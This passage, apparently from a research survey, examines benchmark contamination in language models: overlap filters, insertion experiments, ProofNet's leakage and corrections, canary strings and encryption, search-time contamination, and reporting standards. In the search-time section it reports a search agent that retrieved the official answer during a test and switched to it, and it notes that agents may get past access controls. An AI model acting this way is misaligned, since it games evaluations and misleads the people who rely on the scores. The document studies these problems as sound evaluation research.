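Altered items avoid some of these problems because each new item comes from an old one, but the alteration can change the difficulty. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated a test that changes the requirements or starting code of 89 software tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Familiarity with the original tasks would explain these drops, but so would harder new requirements.

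*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows how an alteration can go too far. It uses a contamination score based on whether seeing other examples from a dataset makes a model less confident about an item, which can be a sign of memorization. Four small models had contamination scores between 21.2% and 78.1% for GSM8K, and 0% for an altered version that gave arithmetic symbols new meanings. The paper concludes that memorization is the only remaining explanation.

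However, examples that use the new meanings also teach the model how to solve the altered problems, so they would raise its confidence in any case. A better comparison would use new problems with ordinary arithmetic.

### What a null result means

A gap near zero means any advantage from overlap was too small for the test to detect, but the items may still be in the training data. Zhang and colleagues found little or no gap for the leading models of 2024 and considered two explanations: the developers might have cleaned the data more carefully, or the models might be good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones.

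They favor the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, overlap may have happened without raising the score much. A gap will also disappear when a model solves nearly everything in both sets, as the best models now do on grade-school arithmetic.

Comparing scores on exposed and new items can also fail because exposure to some items can raise a model's scores on the others. In the MuSR experiment, scores rose both on problems that had duplicates and on those that didn't, so comparing the two halves would have missed most of the effect.

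*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) raises a similar issue for methods that try to remove contamination from a trained model. It trains models on 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions and holds out the other 659. Equal scores on the two halves after treatment don't prove that the model has returned to its original state, since the treatment may have changed its performance on both.

Completion and guessing tests can miss a model that learned from a reworded copy because, as Yang, Chiang and colleagues point out, such a model would not be expected to reproduce the original wording. The zeros for MATH-500 in the continuation test therefore show only that the four models did not recite its problems under those conditions. Positive results also need caution. Angulo and colleagues treat even a gap between original and altered items that is larger than chance would explain as "evidence, not proof"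 that the model relies on familiar patterns.

### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

Suppose that a share *p* of candidate problems overlap with the training data. A filter removes a share *r* of the overlapping problems and, by mistake, a share *f* of the clean ones. The overlapping share of the problems that remain is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose 30% of the candidate problems overlap with the pretraining data (p = 0.3), and the filter removes 60% of those (r = 0.6) and 5% of the clean ones (f = 0.05). Out of 1,000 candidates, the filter keeps 120 of the 300 that overlap and 665 of the 700 that are clean, so about 15% of the finished benchmark still overlaps.

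If a model solves 80% of overlapping problems and 50% of clean ones, it scores about 54.6% on this benchmark. It would have scored 59% without the filter, so a filter that catches 60% of the overlapping problems removes only about half of the score inflation. The table gives the results for weaker and stronger filters, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Overlapping problems removed | Overlapping share left | Score |
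|---|---|---|
| 6% | 29.8% | 58.9% |
| 60% | 15.3% | 54.6% |
| 90% | 4.3% | 51.3% |

In the first row, the filter removes overlapping problems about as often as 13-gram matching removed semantic duplicates of CodeForces problems. The filter is almost useless there because it removes clean problems nearly as often. When *r* and *f* are equal, the share of overlapping problems doesn't change. The comparison with CodeForces is rough because that figure counts pairs of texts, and an author who drops an item after any match would catch a larger share of items.

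A matched set would probably not reveal the remaining inflation of 4.6 points. With 100 problems in each set, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 7 points. Each set would need roughly 900 problems for a 4.6-point gap to be statistically significant.

### Putting test items into training data on purpose

The 30-point advantage in this example is an assumption. Researchers can measure the real advantage by training models from scratch with a known number of copies of test items in the training data.

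In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024, presented at ICML 2025), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks at random points in the training data, each between 4 and 144 times, and held out 10,000 other questions. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the recommended amount under the Chinchilla scaling law. The table shows accuracy in percent.

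| Model size (parameters) | Held out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies added about 6 points for the smallest model and nearly 16 for the two largest. Twelve copies added 30 points for the largest model, which is the advantage assumed above.

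Further training can also remove the advantage a model gains from seeing benchmark questions. When Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions early and then continued training the smallest model on enough new text, even 144 copies stopped making a difference. Four copies raised OLMo-7B's score by 17 points on average, but 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) later repeated the experiment and also found that the effect grows with repetition and fades with further training.

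Many recent models train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so a single early copy of an item may have little effect on them. But models best retained the questions that appeared throughout training. A popular textbook exercise with solutions on many websites is more like those questions than like a single leaked file.

*Hubble* (2025) used models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that, on some benchmarks, a single copy of a question in the pretraining data raised accuracy on that question. The models mostly did no better on questions from the same benchmark that were not in the data, and paraphrased copies of MMLU questions didn't help them answer the originals.

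The apparent contradiction with the results on reworded items and semantic duplicates probably comes from a difference in exposure to test material. Those studies fine-tuned models repeatedly on small datasets full of it, while *Hubble* scattered a few copies through 100 billion tokens or more. Fine-tuning data therefore deserves a more careful search than the rest of a corpus.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, tested whether a model can memorize full solutions rather than the short answers that multiple-choice questions need. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's 5,000 test problems in the training data. Scores stayed near zero up to about 10 copies and rose sharply at around 100. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies.

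The models were only reciting memorized solutions. Rewording the problems or changing their numbers brought the scores back down to almost zero, even for models that had seen hundreds of copies. Sampling tokens more randomly also disrupted recitation, cutting the scores of heavily exposed models by a factor of up to 40. The effect was largest for longer solutions, because one wrong token can make the model depart from the memorized text.

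A small amount of overlap was detectable before it affected the score. When the training data included a single copy of the test set, almost all the models predicted the test set's text better than the researchers estimated any amount of training without it would allow, but they still solved almost none of the problems. A model can therefore have seen an item without its score on that item being inflated.

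The thresholds may be very different for current models. The largest model in this study had 344 million parameters and could solve almost no MATH problems on its own, so it had to recite a solution perfectly or fail. A stronger model may need to remember only the key step, such as which prime to use for a group of order 312, because it can work out the rest.

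## How a clean selection loses its protection after release

Careful selection lowers the chance that a problem's answer is in training data when the benchmark comes out. Publishing the benchmark then puts the problem and its answer online together, and other people copy, translate and correct them.

### ProofNet since 2023

Azerbayev and colleagues released ProofNet on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. The Hugging Face release has the validation and test items in two readable text files, under an MIT license that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute them. After the release, a crawler could collect Lean statements that had made good test items partly because no library contained them.

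Later projects put more of the answers online:

| Public material | What it added |
|---|---|
| Original release | 371 statements in English and Lean 3, with informal proofs |
| ReProver's contributed proofs | Lean proofs of some items |
| Lean 4 ports, from 2024 | The same statements in the current version of Lean |
| ProofNet# | Corrected Lean 4 statements |
| ProofNetVerif | 3,752 attempted translations into Lean, each marked right or wrong |

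Poiroux and colleagues made both ProofNet# and ProofNetVerif. ProofNetVerif tests programs that judge translations, so it has to include correct translations. It includes 1,142, about three for every ProofNet item.

Some developers deliberately left ProofNet out of their training data, and Poiroux gives ProofPile 2, an open collection of mathematical text, as an example. But a benchmark can influence training data that contains none of its items. Lean Workbook, a widely used training set, has about 57,000 pairs of English and Lean statements produced with the help of a translation model trained on ProofNet and another benchmark. Poiroux and colleagues therefore didn't use ProofNet to test models fine-tuned on Lean Workbook.

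Lean Workbook is also one of the sources for the 33.7-billion-token training corpus in *daVinci-Prover* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The team removed duplicate problems and examples that overlapped with their test benchmarks, together about 11.5 million tokens, or 0.034% of the corpus. For Lean code, they stripped out comments and proofs, replaced each theorem's name with a neutral one, and looked for exact matches with every available version of the benchmarks. This finds a renamed theorem but, on its own, misses one with renamed variables. Filtering also can't remove what Lean Workbook's translation model learned from ProofNet, such as ProofNet's way of phrasing statements. That probably matters more for translation tests than for proving.

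Translating web mathematics into Lean in bulk can also supply the missing formal half of an item, including its proof, even if no one copies ProofNet. *OProver* (2026) describes a corpus of 1.77 million Lean statements and 6.86 million checked proofs. A model produced some of the statements by translating ordinary mathematics from Common Crawl and GitHub into Lean, and provers then tried to prove them.

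### What the newest scores can show

Zhu and colleagues report the newest ProofNet proving scores, from November 2026, alongside earlier results. An item counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

| System | Attempts per item | Share of the 186 test items solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | 32 | 30.5% |
| OProver-32B | 32 | 33.2% |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, with proof sketches and tools | 32 | 47.3% |
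| Qwen3.5-35B, trained by Zhu and colleagues | 8 | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8 | 56.5% |

The last two systems ran in a program that let them search mathlib, check their code in Lean and revise it over as many as 30 turns. The table therefore compares whole setups and doesn't show how much each model gained from exposure to ProofNet. It also leaves out the strongest closed models, which would probably score much higher, since four systems have already solved every problem on ProofBench.

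Comparisons are easier to interpret when both models start from the same base model. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B directly and trained another on 33 billion tokens before fine-tuning it. The first solved 28.4% of ProofNet and the second 40.4%. Both copies had the same pretraining, so any overlap between ProofNet and the pretraining data should affect both. The extra corpus might still contain near-duplicates that the filter missed, but scores also rose by 12 points on miniF2F and 17 on a set of algebra exercises, so leaked ProofNet items are unlikely to be the main cause. With the same training, the larger Qwen3.5 models solved only two or three more items, which is too few to mean much.

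Failures can also be informative. If a Lean statement is provable and a model that probably saw the textbook solution still can't prove it in Lean, the model lacks some skill that the item requires.

Translation scores are close to the maximum. The Wizwand leaderboard *Auto-formalization on ProofNet (test)* lists 97.9% for LongCat-Flash-Prover in March 2026, with eight attempts per item, and more than 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The best result in the original paper was 16.1%. These scores can no longer separate the leading models, and a memorized Lean statement would count as a correct translation. However, nearly a third of the uncorrected Lean 4 statements are wrong, so if the judge had compared answers with them, even a perfect translator would have scored far below several of these models. The judge therefore probably used corrected statements or the English text, and the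 high scores are not evidence that models memorized the old errors.

### Correcting a benchmark that has already leaked

Poiroux first said that more than 25% of the Lean 4 pairs were inaccurate, and the later paper counted 118 faulty entries, or 31.8%. The paper examined two ports, both translated directly from Lean 3 with few changes, and Poiroux thought many of the mistakes were also in the original.

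Poiroux planned to release the corrected version of ProofNet only on Hugging Face, because he believed that developers scraped GitHub more often. Jason Rute disagreed and called Hugging Face datasets "prime training material". Poiroux accepted this and asked what he should do instead. Rute suggested canary strings, markers that help developers find and remove test data, but added that it might be too late for ProofNet, even the corrected version.

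Neither of them offered data on which site developers scrape more, and the answer probably differs between developers. Avoiding GitHub could protect only the corrections, because the English statements, informal proofs and older Lean statements were already on GitHub. It also doesn't stop an AI agent from finding the Hugging Face copy during a test.

Leaving the errors in place would have been worse. Poiroux pointed out that automatically grading translations against faulty references favors models that make the same mistakes as the human annotators. A model that memorized the old file would benefit most. Correcting the references removes that advantage for the affected items, at least until models train on the corrections.

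The same can happen with proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the Lean statement about groups of order 312, which has a trivial proof, as an example of an incomplete statement. If someone publishes that proof, a model can memorize it and pass. Once the statement requires a prime that divides 312, the trivial proof fails and the model has to do the counting.

Correcting a benchmark's errors can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues manually repaired 20 problems with provable defects from four benchmarks. Neither prover they tested had solved any of the originals, which were impossible to prove. After the repairs, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Pass rates fell, however, when the researchers replaced ProofNet statements that were too weak with the stronger versions in ProofNet#. These two effects can partly cancel in a total score, so a stable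 score doesn't mean the errors were harmless.

Automated checks found five defects in a Lean 4 copy of ProofNet and one in ProofNet#. The checks catch only errors that a program can prove, such as contradictory assumptions, so they miss most mistranslations.

Human auditors also make mistakes. One exercise asks for a subspace *U* of a finite-dimensional space *V* that meets the null space of a linear map *T* only at zero and whose image under *T* is the whole range of *T*. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional" but is still true, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that the theorem needs this condition. Under the axiom of choice, which mathlib accepts, every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and any complement of the null space works as *U*.

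Each correction also creates another version, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that researchers often don't report which one they used. Even the version labeled "original" in their audit is a Lean 4 file from DeepSeek's GitHub repository. A score is hard to interpret without knowing the exact version, because a model may have been trained on one version and tested on another.

### What release protections depend on

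The canary strings that Rute suggested are distinctive codes in a benchmark's files. They work only if everyone who copies the data keeps the code and developers delete any training document that contains it. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) found many benchmark copies on Hugging Face without the canary. Somebody had removed it from some copies of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions.

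Little public evidence exists about how consistently developers search for canaries. ProofPile 2 and *daVinci-Prover* show that some developers exclude benchmarks they know about, but outsiders can't check this for closed corpora. Even developers who try to keep benchmarks out may fail, since about half of the ZebraLogic test set got into Olmo 3's openly documented training data.

Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues recommend encrypting test files before release. The key can be public because the aim is only to keep readable text away from crawlers. Encryption requires no cooperation from AI developers, but it fails as soon as someone uploads a decrypted copy. Requiring users to request access has the same weakness. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA both restrict access on Hugging Face, yet Han and colleagues found unrestricted copies that other users had posted. Han's group also expects more capable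 agents to get past simple encryption and access controls.

Jacovi and colleagues also want a license that forbids distributing modified versions. Such a license gives authors grounds to request a takedown, but it doesn't stop copying or training. It would also have made ProofNet harder to repair, because the Lean 4 ports and ProofNet# are modified versions.

Authors can replace old items with new ones, but each new set is protected only until developers train on it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) does this for agents that search the web. According to OpenTrain, a website that summarizes the paper, its 335 questions depend on facts published in the 90 days before its construction. Every agent scored below 2% without search. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, an older benchmark. Some of that gap may reflect harder questions, but the scores below 2% are good evidence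 that the models didn't already know the answers.

### Publishing questions that models can use but not learn

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing each question as the numbers a model computes while reading it, instead of as text.

When a language model reads a question, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token. The model stores them so that it doesn't have to reread the question for each new word of its answer. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing these stored numbers, one more list for the question's last token, and the correct answer in plain text. A model can use the stored numbers and the extra list to write an answer. Ordinary training needs the question's tokens, which the published file leaves out.

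These numbers work only with the model that produced them, the anchor model. To test another model, an evaluator would have to use a few plain-text examples to work out how to convert them. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite evidence from related problems. For example, researchers have joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another with a simple linear layer and lost little accuracy. Converting a long mathematical question is more demanding because every symbol must stay the same.

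The proposal also requires that the text be impractical to recover, which seems hard to achieve. In the first layer of a standard model, a token's value depends only on the token itself. Anyone with the anchor model's weights could compute this value for every token in the vocabulary, then recover the question by looking up which token matches each value.

The format would suit ProofNet badly even if that problem were solved. In a translation test, the correct answer is a Lean statement, which reveals the question. In a proving test, Lean can't check the proof unless the statement is readable.

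### Finding the answer during the test

None of these protections stops a model with web access from finding a public copy during the test. For a ProofNet item, the model could find the benchmark's own files, the contributed proofs or a solution manual for the textbook.

Han and colleagues tested three search agents from the company Perplexity and counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face copy of the benchmark. This happened for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 2–4% in GPQA and 1% in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found the official one, and switched to it.

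Accuracy on the contaminated questions fell by about 15% when they were rerun with Hugging Face blocked. If this means percentage points, the total score on Humanity's Last Exam falls by only about half a point, which matters mainly when leading models are nearly tied.

The method misses leaks on other sites. Perplexity's Deep Research agent scored about three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it, and blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of the gain. The rest could come from legitimate sources or from copies of the benchmark on other sites. Limiting the search to pages from before the benchmark's release also lowered scores, which suggests that later copies and discussions helped. However, the date filter was unreliable for pages with missing dates.

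In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used six sets of medical questions to look for leaks across the web. Their main agent, Tongyi Deep Research, retrieved an explicit answer for 507 of the 2,089 questions from MedMCQA, an older benchmark built from medical entrance exams. Many of these questions are on exam-preparation sites, so they would be easy to find even if nobody had made a benchmark from them.

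Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4% on a 149-question subset of Humanity's Last Exam. This figure is probably too high. It matches the gap between the agent's score on the full subset (24.8%) and its score on the questions whose search results showed no sign of a benchmark (20.8%), but those two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. The agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most two percentage points.

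The most reliable remedy is to run the test without a network connection. This is easy in a Lean test because the evaluator can keep Lean, mathlib and a library search tool on the same machine. The program that Zhu and colleagues used has seven tools for editing files, searching them and checking proofs, and none of them searches the web. If the model runs on a company's servers, the evaluator also has to turn off any built-in search.

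A test of web research can't go offline in the same way. Han and colleagues recommend combining several source filters and checking the logs for exact test questions. Both teams published their logs, which lets others repeat this check. But Han and colleagues warn that shared logs can spread benchmark questions beyond their original source.

### What evaluators disclose

Readers can account for these problems only if evaluators report what they did. Angulo and colleagues audited 38 documents for this kind of reporting. For the first capability score in each main text, two outside coders recorded whether the document fully reported a control for each kind of contamination, only mentioned it, or left it out.

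| Kind | Fully reported | Mentioned or fully reported | Coders chose the same code | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5% | 21% | 69% | 0.33 |
| Derivative | 0% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Temporal | 8% | 16% | 83% | 0.31 |
| Distributional | 8% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Acquired | 5% | 38% | 55% | 0.24 |

No document addressed all five kinds. The rates for acquired contamination cover only the 21 documents in which the model could obtain answers during the test, so 5% is one document.

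Kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond chance, from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. All of these values are low. One coder recoded five documents and reached 0.84 against their own earlier codes. The zeros for derivative and distributional contamination are less worrying than they look, because both coders marked almost every document as containing nothing on these topics and would often have agreed by chance. The audit therefore gives good evidence that such reporting is rare, but it doesn't show that coders can recognize it when it exists.

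The disagreement about acquired contamination is more serious, because more than half of the remaining disputes were about whether it could apply to the evaluation at all. The sample is also small, and the audit measures only what developers reported, so a developer may have cleaned its data without saying so.

Angulo and colleagues propose a short record to accompany each published score. It has four fields:

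- results for different groups of items
- the testing setup, including the number of attempts
- the status of each kind of contamination
- whether others can generate fresh items

They attach it to the score rather than to the benchmark, because a benchmark's author can't know whether a later evaluator will give the model web access.

For each kind of contamination, the evaluator enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". "Unknown" is allowed because outsiders can't check a closed corpus, so requiring a definite answer would penalize honest evaluators and encourage guesses. Unlike a blank, it also shows that the evaluator considered the question. For each "unknown", the evaluator adds whether the answer is impossible to verify, unchecked or confidential.

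The entries are self-reported, so the record makes omissions easy to see but can't prevent false claims. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 56.5% on ProofNet, it might look like this:

| Entry | Status |
|---|---|
| Groups of items | One score for all 186 test items |
| Testing setup | Eight attempts of up to 30 turns, with fixed versions of Lean and mathlib |
| Direct | Unknown, because DeepSeek's training corpus is not public |
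| Derivative | Not controlled, because textbook solutions are online |
| Temporal | Not applicable, because the theorems already had proofs |
| Distributional | Unknown without a test on altered items |
| Acquired | No web search tool, but unknown without a review of the logs and monitoring of the test environment |
| Fresh items | None, because the set is fixed |

DeepSeek could resolve the entry for direct contamination by searching its corpus for every public version of ProofNet. The evaluators could resolve the other two unknowns, one by testing altered exercises and the other by monitoring the test environment and reviewing the logs.
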